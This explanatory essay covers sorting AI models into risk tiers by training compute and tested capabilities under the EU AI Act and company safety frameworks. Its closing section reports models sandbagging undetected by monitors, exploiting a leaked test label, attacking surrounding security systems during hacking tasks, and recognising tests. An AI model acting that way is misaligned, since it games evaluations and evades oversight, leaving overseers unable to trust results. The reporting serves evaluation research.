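# Sorting AI models and developers into risk tiers by capability and behavioural similarity

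## What is sorted into tiers, and what a tier decides

Risk tiering means sorting AI models or their developers into categories that determine in advance how much testing, security and disclosure each must provide. Both legislation and AI companies' own safety policies use such categories. The practice is older than AI. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting convened by an Oxford research initiative, takes nuclear power and aviation as the examples to follow. Risk managers in those industries estimate how likely and how severe a given harm would be, then decide which combinations of likelihood and severity they will accept.

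In the memo, a risk tier is a category, based on expected harm, that determines in advance which safeguards and responses apply to the systems in it. The sample tiers, from lowest to highest, are "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable". In an illustrative example, an 85% chance of fairly minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious harm might both be unacceptable. The same tier can therefore cover minor harms that are likely and serious harms that are unlikely. Setting the responses in advance matters because a company then has to decide what it will do about a dangerous model before it has one to sell.

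### Models, versions, families and developers

A developer trains a large network once, at great expense, and then makes several versions of it, such as one for conversation, another with access to a web browser, and perhaps one without the usual refusals, which testers use to find the most harmful things the network can do. Related models of different sizes make up a family. People use "model" loosely for all of these, so whoever does the sorting has to say whether a tier applies to the network, a version or the family, because each could belong in a different tier.

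Independent experts wrote one solution into the glossary of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter is part of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. For risk assessment, "model" in the Code means every version that contributes to the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. When the Code compares models, it uses the word to mean a single version.

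A company might sell a chatbot that refuses questions about nerve agents and keep an unguarded version of the same network for its testers. The Code's broad meaning includes the unguarded version. It should, because someone who looked only at the chatbot might put it in a low tier, yet a thief who copied the company's files, or a user who found a way round the refusals, would have something close to the unguarded version. Comparison needs the narrower meaning, since a test score applies to a particular version with particular tools. A favourable result for the version without web access therefore does not establish how the version with web access would perform.

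Sorting developers makes more sense where a duty concerns the whole company, such as securing its computers or reporting accidents to the authorities. The AI Act imposes its duties on the "provider", which *Article 3* of the Act defines as the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. But the class of the model determines which duties the provider has. Some other laws sort the companies themselves.

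### Tiers, rankings and clusters

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores of that kind produce a ranking, but no duty follows from a company's place in it. The ranking alone also can't show whether the top company does enough, since a company could rank first even if all of them were careless.

A cluster is a group of models that an algorithm finds closer to one another than to the rest, by a chosen measure of distance. Membership shows only that the models are similar by that measure. They may all be harmless or all be dangerous, and somebody has to test at least one of them to find out.

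Unlike a ranking or a cluster, a tier comes with duties and can be defined before any model belongs to it. Companies that sign the Code must generally define, for each systemic risk, at least one tier that their model has not yet reached, and outline the safeguards that tier would require.

The distinction is less tidy in the law. The AI Act's upper class of models depends on "high-impact capabilities", and under Article 3 these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. So there is a ranking inside the tier. In principle a model could drop out of the class without changing at all, because others had overtaken it, though whatever harm it could do on the day it entered is presumably still possible. (Defences may have improved in the meantime, but nothing in the definition depends on that.)

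### Three methods, and what they measure

The simplest way to sort models is to set a threshold on some measured quantity and place any model above it in a higher tier. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as "general-purpose", meaning able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language, or images or video from text.

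Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is typically proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single figure reflects both. Providers can estimate it fairly easily, but the Commission calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities.

A threshold can also be based on a model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks and other tests to assign models to capability levels that the developers define themselves.

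The second method is comparison. Under the Code, a provider can argue that a new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", one that it has already assessed or that was on the market before the Code, and so avoid part of the testing. Two models are similar under the Code only if their capabilities, propensities and affordances are all materially alike. Capability is what a model can do when properly prompted, equipped and tested. Propensity is what it tends to do. An affordance is something the model's setting lets it do, through the tools, access and computing power it has there.

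A model's ability to find exploitable flaws in server software is a capability. Whether it starts looking for them when its user only asked for a spreadsheet is a matter of propensity, and a network connection through which it could reach a server is an affordance. A company can change a model's affordances overnight by adding a tool, without changing the model itself. The Code requires the definition of every systemic-risk tier to include capabilities, but makes propensities optional. That priority seems right for misuse, where a human supplies the bad intent, but less obviously right for loss of control, where the model's own tendencies are a large part of the danger.

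Clustering is useful when there are too many models to test one by one. New software around a model, or a new technique for using more computing power on each answer, can make an old model more capable long after its release. Nobody is likely to retest every old model each time this happens, so Caputo and colleagues suggest grouping those that used similar amounts of compute and data, then testing one model from each group with the new techniques. They think such models probably respond alike, but say somebody still has to establish whether they do.

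### Risk levels for uses, classes for models

Many readers will know the AI Act for its four risk levels. These sort AI systems, which are finished applications, by what people use them for. The German regulator sets them out in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*:

| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; manipulative systems | Prohibition |
| High | Decisions on credit; AI in medical devices | Conformity assessment and strict rules |
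| Limited | Chatbots; generators of text and images | Duty to inform users |
| Minimal or none | Spam filters | No particular obligations |

The same model can filter a bank's spam and help decide who gets a loan. It is then part of both a minimal-risk system and a high-risk system, so this table offers no sensible way to assign the model a single level. The Bundesnetzagentur notes that the four levels apply only to AI systems.

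General-purpose models have a separate scheme with two classes. Providers of any such model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with fewer requirements for open-source releases. The higher class is for models with "systemic risk", which is large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

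A provider that builds its own model into its own product and sells the product has duties under both schemes, those for models and those for systems, according to a recital of the Act in the copy hosted by the Future of Life Institute.

Before the Act was final, The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed a single set of tiers for models and systems. The bottom tier was generative AI systems, which had more than 400 providers by the think tank's count. General-purpose models came next, with about 14 providers, and cutting-edge models were at the top, with about 10. Tiers appeal largely because they limit how many companies bear the most duties. Under this proposal, the full list would have applied to about ten companies and not to several hundred others. The Act kept a small top tier but classified models separately from systems.

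### Two kinds of misclassification

Any sorting will put some dangerous models too low and some harmless ones too high. A participant in the public consultation that accompanied *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) said that a compute threshold set too low subjects too many models to scrutiny, while one set too high becomes "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk". Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better measurement.

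The European Commission's guidelines don't count a model that only transcribes speech as general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP and so meets their criterion. They also make an exception for models that fall short of the criterion but are still general. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges a similar problem with the higher threshold for systemic risk, because some models below it may still pose such risks. The reasons it gives are reach, scalability and scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

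The two errors harm different people. When a dangerous model is placed in too low a tier, most of the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims of an attack that the model made easier. When a harmless model is placed in too high a tier, the developer pays for tests and security it did not need. The Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations of a systemic risk, which is a significant delay for a product. Safeguards against biological weapons can also hinder users doing useful biomedical work, and regulators and outside evaluators spend time on the wrong model.

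A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from leaving a dangerous model in the lower tier, and *H* the loss from putting a harmless one in the higher tier. The higher tier is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, that is, when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *H*, a 1% chance of danger is enough to reach the threshold. But if the company does the sorting and would itself suffer only a small part of *L*, say four times *H*, its threshold rises to 20%. This can happen even if everyone is honest, because the company is counting only its own losses.

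Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds had the second-highest average agreement, 1.54. Respondents also split by sector on whether training compute should be used to identify systems for further scrutiny, with those from the private sector averaging −0.17 and the others 0.79. We would expect such a gap if people give more weight to the sorting errors that would harm them. But this is weak evidence, because only about a fifth of respondents who gave a sector came from the private sector, and they may simply think less of compute as a measure.

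A common remedy is to deliberately favour the safer error. Caputo and colleagues recommend a buffer below each line, so that borderline models go into the higher tier. The buffer should be wider where measurement is poorer and where the tier is more severe. The Code likewise requires a safety margin, which has to allow for tests that missed some of a model's capabilities and for safeguards that users defeat. A buffer does not make measurements more accurate, and it puts more harmless models in the higher tier.

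### What to settle before sorting

The right width for the buffer and the quality of evidence needed depend on what the tier triggers. A crude measure is good enough if it only triggers more tests, because those tests will clear most of the models it wrongly caught, but it is far too crude to justify halting development. The experts in the survey drew roughly this distinction. They gave moderate support (0.68) to compute thresholds for finding systems that need a closer look, and agreed much more strongly (1.20) that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

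Whoever sets the tiers also has to decide which error is worse, preferably in writing and before assessing any particular model. The answer can differ from one boundary to another. Wrongly holding back a model that helps doctors is worse than wrongly asking its developer for another document, and missing a bioweapons capability is worse than either. Caputo and colleagues would like to weigh the benefits of a release against its risks but doubt that anyone can yet measure them well enough to compare. For now, the ratio of *L* to *H* is a political judgment, which they think governments and public deliberation should settle, with companies supplying the technical knowledge.

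A tiering scheme also has to specify how often to reassess tiers. A model's tier can become out of date when the model changes or when someone finds a new way around its safeguards. The survey's respondents favoured checking before deployment (1.46), at regular intervals (1.41) and with every new version (1.30), and were close to neutral on checking before training starts (0.46). Caputo and colleagues, however, want a provisional tier before training, based on a forecast, because protection against theft has to be in place during training.

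The lines between tiers also need revisiting. Signatories of the Code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market, and sooner if they have reason to, such as a serious incident. The European Commission must review the AI Act's list of high-risk uses every year. The Act sets no schedule for reviewing the systemic-risk threshold, but requires the Commission to amend it "when necessary". The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, and warned when it was published that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years.

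## Drawing a line by training compute

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk class. The European Commission doesn't have to test the model before the presumption applies. The provider can try to rebut it, but bears the burden of proof.

### From the threshold to the duties

*Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the line, or after the provider learns that it will. The notification must include the information that shows this. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, according to the Act's recitals, providers should know before a model is finished whether it will cross the line, because training takes so much planning.

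It is less clear how early developers know that a model will cross the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that a developer would typically be sure one to three weeks before the final pre-training run. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a network learns to predict text. A regulator has little to assess at that point, so the study proposes an early notice, a fuller one after training and a last one when the model is final. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must also confirm their safety framework within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, according to the Code's safety chapter (in the copy of the Commission's text that carries the chairs' statement).

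A provider that wants to contest the presumption has to send arguments with its notification showing that "exceptionally", because of the model's specific characteristics, the model does not present systemic risks. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities. A company whose model trails the current leaders on every broad test could make such an argument. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the model stays in the class.

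The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. It can do the same when it discovers a model that a provider should have reported. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 does not mention this right for models classified through the presumption.

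The European Commission can change the training-compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the AI Act gives it, without reopening the whole law. Article 51 lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change.

### Estimating the compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good first estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

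Tokens are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network performs about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and the training algorithm performs about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens comes out below the line:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

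One with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens is nearly four times above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Two of Meta's Llama 3 models have these sizes, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used for AI, gives the same totals for them. The smaller model would have crossed the line if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens. Meta could have calculated that from the training plan.

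The alternative is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that providers report both results and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product. Estimates of 8 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 would then give 1.02 × 10^25, putting the model just inside the higher class. A discrepancy of this size doesn't affect the class of the 405-billion-parameter model, but it can decide the class of a model near the line.

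### What the formula leaves out

The legal definition of training compute is wider than the formula. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes Recital 111 of the Act, which covers all activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). A provider that applies the formula only to its pre-training data may therefore underreport its training compute.

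One source of the difference is reinforcement learning, a phase in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. Post-training, which includes this phase, used to take very little compute. Erben and colleagues put the fine-tuning of the 405-billion-parameter Llama at about 1% of its pre-training compute. But they report that DeepSeek's R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, used about 20% of its compute for post-training. With the same split, the 70-billion-parameter model's total would rise from 6.3 × 10^24 to 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the line. It would cross once post-training reached 37% of the total. When the study appeared, DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models that had shared details of how it divided its compute, so outsiders could not tell how close others were to that share.

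Synthetic data is text that a model generates for use in training. The recital counts the computation used to produce it. Erben and colleagues would count that computation only if the data depends on the current state of the model in training, and would leave out standard datasets that developers can reuse. Their rule is easier to administer, but a company could then generate one very large dataset and train several models on it without counting the computation towards any of their totals.

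Distillation means training a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The formula gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP for a student with 8 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, even if training its teacher took 10^26 FLOP. The study would add the computation that the teacher performs to guide the student. It is hard to see a fair way to divide the teacher's own training compute among all the students that might learn from it.

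The formula also excludes the computing power a model uses when it runs. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it can't solve in a minute, but its training compute is the same either way. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to run-time computing. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to reach frontier capabilities from below a training threshold: using a lot of computing power at run time, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing model. Signatories of the Code accept that their risk assessments should consider the computing resources available when a model runs, but this only helps with models already in the higher class.

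Most of these omissions make a model look smaller than it is, but model merging can make one look larger. If a developer combines two separately trained models, adding their compute together overstates the merged model's capabilities, which don't grow in proportion.

### Why regulators use compute anyway

The best argument for using training compute is that a provider can estimate it before training begins, in time to arrange protection against theft. Benchmarks cannot be run that early because there is no model to test.

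Training compute is also easy to calculate and roughly tracks the cost of training. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI infers that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold in this range mostly exempts universities and small companies, at least if they train their own models from scratch.

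Larger training runs lead to better prediction of text in Epoch's data on 231 language models, which Erben and colleagues reproduce. But they describe compute as weakly correlated with performance averaged over many tasks, and as an unreliable predictor of performance on any single task. This is a serious limitation for risk tiers, because helping with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid is a fairly specific task.

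Whether the figure is hard to dispute depends on who has the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute or confirm that companies have disclosed all relevant training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the two estimates, obtaining usage data from cloud companies, protecting whistleblowers and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. But that last check would also cast suspicion on companies that had reported honestly and found a better way to train.

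### How compute drifts from capability

Companies do find better ways to train. Where a developer does not publish enough detail, Epoch estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, and it tested this method on models whose true compute it knew:

| Model | Actual training compute | Compute implied by its scores |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 |
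| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The last two models are below the legal line but scored like models above it. Some of this is noise, since the method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average and were too low for other models in the test. Still, if the compute estimated from a model's scores can differ from its training compute by a factor of two or three, the line will separate some models of about equal ability.

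The training compute needed for a given capability tends to fall over time. On GSM8K, a test of mathematical reasoning, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that added about 2% to its compute. Small models like this can handle a narrower range of tasks than large ones, so the result is weaker evidence about general ability. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, algorithms roughly double in efficiency every 8 to 17 months. If that is right, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take between about 4 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026.

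Whether the threshold should fall depends on what the tier is for. If regulators want to catch every model with a given dangerous ability, they have to lower the threshold as methods improve, and it will catch more models every year. If they want to catch only the most advanced models, they can raise it, because the leading companies have generally used their efficiency gains to train larger models. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only for this second purpose, to pick out the top 10 to 20 models. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also fits this purpose, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The drawback is that a model trained with little compute that has caught up with last year's leaders gets attention only if the Commission designates it.

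A compute line may also influence how companies build models. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) examine this in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, written for CERRE, a Brussels think tank. CERRE's summary of the paper, *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, raises the concern that thresholds lock in particular technologies and business models without reliably capturing risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, but they are not responsible for its contents. Erben and colleagues favour compute thresholds, but they also expect a threshold to steer developers away from promising techniques that need a lot of compute.

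### How many models are above the line

In 2024, very few models exceeded the threshold. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) identified only one model available in the EU with officially reported training compute above it, Inflection-2. Outside estimates put a few more above it, including GPT-4. By April 2025 there were about 30, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which used Epoch's data.

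Epoch's own list has 33 models. Epoch has high-precision estimates for 9 of them and low-precision estimates for 14, and calls the other 10 speculative. It names another 22 that it believes are below the line but can't confidently rule out. The newest models listed are from mid-2025, so more than a year of releases is missing. The number in late 2026 is almost certainly higher, so the figure of 33 is best quoted with its date.

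Two widely repeated figures from spring 2026 look inconsistent with this. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* attributed a count of 12 "notable" models to an April Epoch report. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* then said the count had risen from 12 to more than 30 in under two weeks. That surge cannot have happened, because the count from Epoch's data was already about 30 a year earlier.

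The two figures probably come from different selections of models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts only notable models, those that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically significant, and counts a base model and its later variants once. Such choices change the totals a lot. At the lower line of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch thought at least 324 models were likely to qualify, of which 156 were notable. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* gave Epoch's count at the same line as at least 201, with another 126 possible. Nobody has shown which selection produces 12. The May article also has frontier compute growing 44 times a year, roughly ten times the rate that Erben and colleagues report for 2018 to 2024, so its numbers deserve little weight.

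The Code chairs assumed 5 to 15 providers, counting companies rather than models. The 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list come from 12 developers, so the assumption was about right for that list. Some of those developers may not offer their models in the EU, which would make the number of providers smaller.

The number of companies may since have grown. In October 2026 Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. If all of them had systemic-risk models, the total would be double the chairs' upper figure. But the Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information does not establish which class a model is in.

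The number of models will probably keep rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. Even if only a few companies develop them, each model would need a notification and either an assessment or a successful argument against one.

### A fixed line or a moving one

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also describe a threshold that moves with the frontier, for example one set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Epoch's list has numerical estimates for 25 of its 33 models, and the largest is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok-3. Based on that estimate, the moving threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than half the fixed one.

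| Line | Models at or above it, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 25 |
| One-tenth of the largest run (4.6 × 10^25) | 6 |
| Fixed at 10^26 | 2 |

The eight models without estimates include several of the most capable on the list, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the figures in the last two rows are probably too low.

Raising a fixed compute threshold only delays the point at which many models exceed it. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, a rate that multiplies it by ten in about a year and a half. Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2027 figure is roughly the number of models that were above 10^25 FLOP in spring 2025. Epoch AI's slower and faster scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528 models, but the number rises in all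 of its scenarios.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run keeps the top class small. Longterm Wiki gives forecasts of 14 to 16 models in 2028 for a relative threshold, against 100 to 200 for an absolute one. But a provider planning a training run can't be sure where the line will be when the run finishes, and one competitor's enormous run could take everyone else out of the class without making any of their models safer. The line would also depend on that one run being public and on an accurate estimate of its compute. Erben and colleagues offer a variant that follows the general trend of large runs, which would reduce the influence of any one company.

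A moving line also does not correct for the changing relationship between compute and capability. A line at 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP would put Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a 2023 model trained with an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, in the higher class. It would exclude Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much stronger 2025 model trained with 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

A sensible compromise would be a fixed threshold with scheduled revisions, so that providers know what it will be for the next six or twelve months. The Act permits this but does not require it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Article 51 contains no formula for automatic adjustment, so each change needs a decision by the Commission.

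### The review of the threshold in 2026

Pressure for such a decision goes back at least to July 2025, when the Code was published. In their statement, the chairs asked the Commission to update the threshold or use other means of limiting the duties to the most advanced models, including a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capability, and published enforcement priorities. The same month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. The Commission planned to brief member states in September.

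In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which was based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

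The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of 8 July amended the AI Act but did not change the threshold. The European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has 10^25 FLOP and marks no amendment. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Judging by the official text, the review of the threshold was still unresolved when the Commission began enforcing the systemic-risk duties.

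Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the higher class and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. The chairs gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models whose providers have the extra duties, and Epoch's list includes all three, but neither the chairs nor Epoch can designate a model. Epoch's entries for these three are also among its speculative ones, and only the companies know how much compute they used.

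## Placing a model by what it can do

Training compute is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen or break into a bank, so AI companies also test for such abilities directly and sort their models by the results. A company usually starts with a harm it wants to prevent and identifies the capability a model would need to cause that harm or help someone else cause it. The company then chooses tests for that capability and sets a threshold, all of which it can do before the model exists. Once there is a model, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and somebody decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

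### From a harm to a line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if tests can measure it and it could plausibly lead to such a harm. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework because it did not meet these criteria, and moved nuclear weapons to a research list, partly because nobody can fully study that risk without classified information.

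Three capabilities remain, each with two levels:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of practically relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
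| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

OpenAI classes a capability as High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. It requires adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one. The 2025 framework says that OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. An earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI removed because they played no part in its decisions.

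Anthropic makes a similar distinction in biology and chemistry, where its CB-1 threshold concerns known weapons and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its "critical capability levels" for the threats it thinks need the strictest governance. It runs early-warning tests and applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of these levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

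Definitions like these are too general to test directly, so a company has to find something narrower that it can measure. OpenAI's reasoning about novices and known pathogens appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September 2026. The company thinks that one of the main obstacles for a novice is laboratory skill, especially the troubleshooting that people usually learn by doing. It therefore gives the model four sets of questions about experiments that have gone wrong and other practical laboratory problems, and compares the scores with those of experts:

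| Test | Line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Three of the lines are set at roughly the score that one in five experts exceeded. The line for tacit knowledge is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. Both are reasonable conventions, but a model that outscores most virologists on written questions may still be unable to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. OpenAI calls these lines "indicative" and bases its final decision on all the evidence. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. It then makes a recommendation,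 which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

Because so much is left to judgment, the choice of tests matters a great deal. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, complains that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations, so outsiders have to look for them in the system cards. In the cards, OpenAI is fairly frank about how rough its thresholds are. To test whether Astra was Critical in biology, it used four prediction tasks, three of them new and built on unpublished experiments. It set the thresholds for the new tasks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and wrote that setting them was difficult. Astra fell below the threshold on all four tasks. For example, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60 when predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein.

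### Getting the best performance out of a model

A model may score badly because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. The second case, called under-elicitation, can put a dangerous model in a low tier. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

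Refusals alone can decide whether a model scores above or below the line. In the tacit knowledge test, Astra refused so many questions that its raw score was well below the line, but its score was 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a success. Astra would presumably have got some of those questions wrong, so 90% is an upper bound and the true score could be on either side of the line. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse gives a better estimate, and OpenAI did this for the Critical biology tests.

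A model may also recognise that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. It could also pick up unintended hints. In one of OpenAI's older biology tests, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of Astra worked out the number from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". The finished model scored zero, so the hint evidently did not help it much, but OpenAI is retiring the test.

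Sandbagging is harder to detect than a leaked hint. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on purpose, the model was able to do so without the company's monitors catching it. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag unprompted, and OpenAI found it better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting safety restrictions. But a tester who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or is hiding it. OpenAI's policy is to find a test that overcomes sandbagging or else to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities.

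Tests of propensity have the same problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with very hard hacking tasks and a tempting shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. OpenAI later cautioned in the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and that readers should consider it alongside the evidence that the model sometimes recognises tests.

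### A result near the line

Suppose a company sets its line at a success rate of 50%, and its model succeeds in 46 of 100 tasks. The model is below the line, but another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error gives the typical size of that variation:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) ≈ 0.05

The result is 4 percentage points below the line, with a standard error of about 5 points. If every true success rate was equally plausible before the test (a "flat prior"), there is about a 21% chance that the model's true rate is above 50%. With 460 successes in 1,000 tasks, the chance would be about 0.5%.

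Whether the model belongs in the higher tier depends on the rule for uncertain cases. One rule moves a model up only if the evidence proves that it is above the line. Another moves it up unless the evidence rules this out. If "proves" means a probability of at least 95% that the model is above the line, and "rules out" means a probability below 5%, the first rule requires at least 59 successes and the second at least 42. A model with 46 successes, or any other score from 42 to 58, moves up only under the second rule.

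If a model has a 21% chance of being dangerous, the higher tier is the better choice when missing a dangerous model does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as burdening a harmless one. The ratio is surely much higher for a capability that could help kill thousands of people, which favours the second rule.

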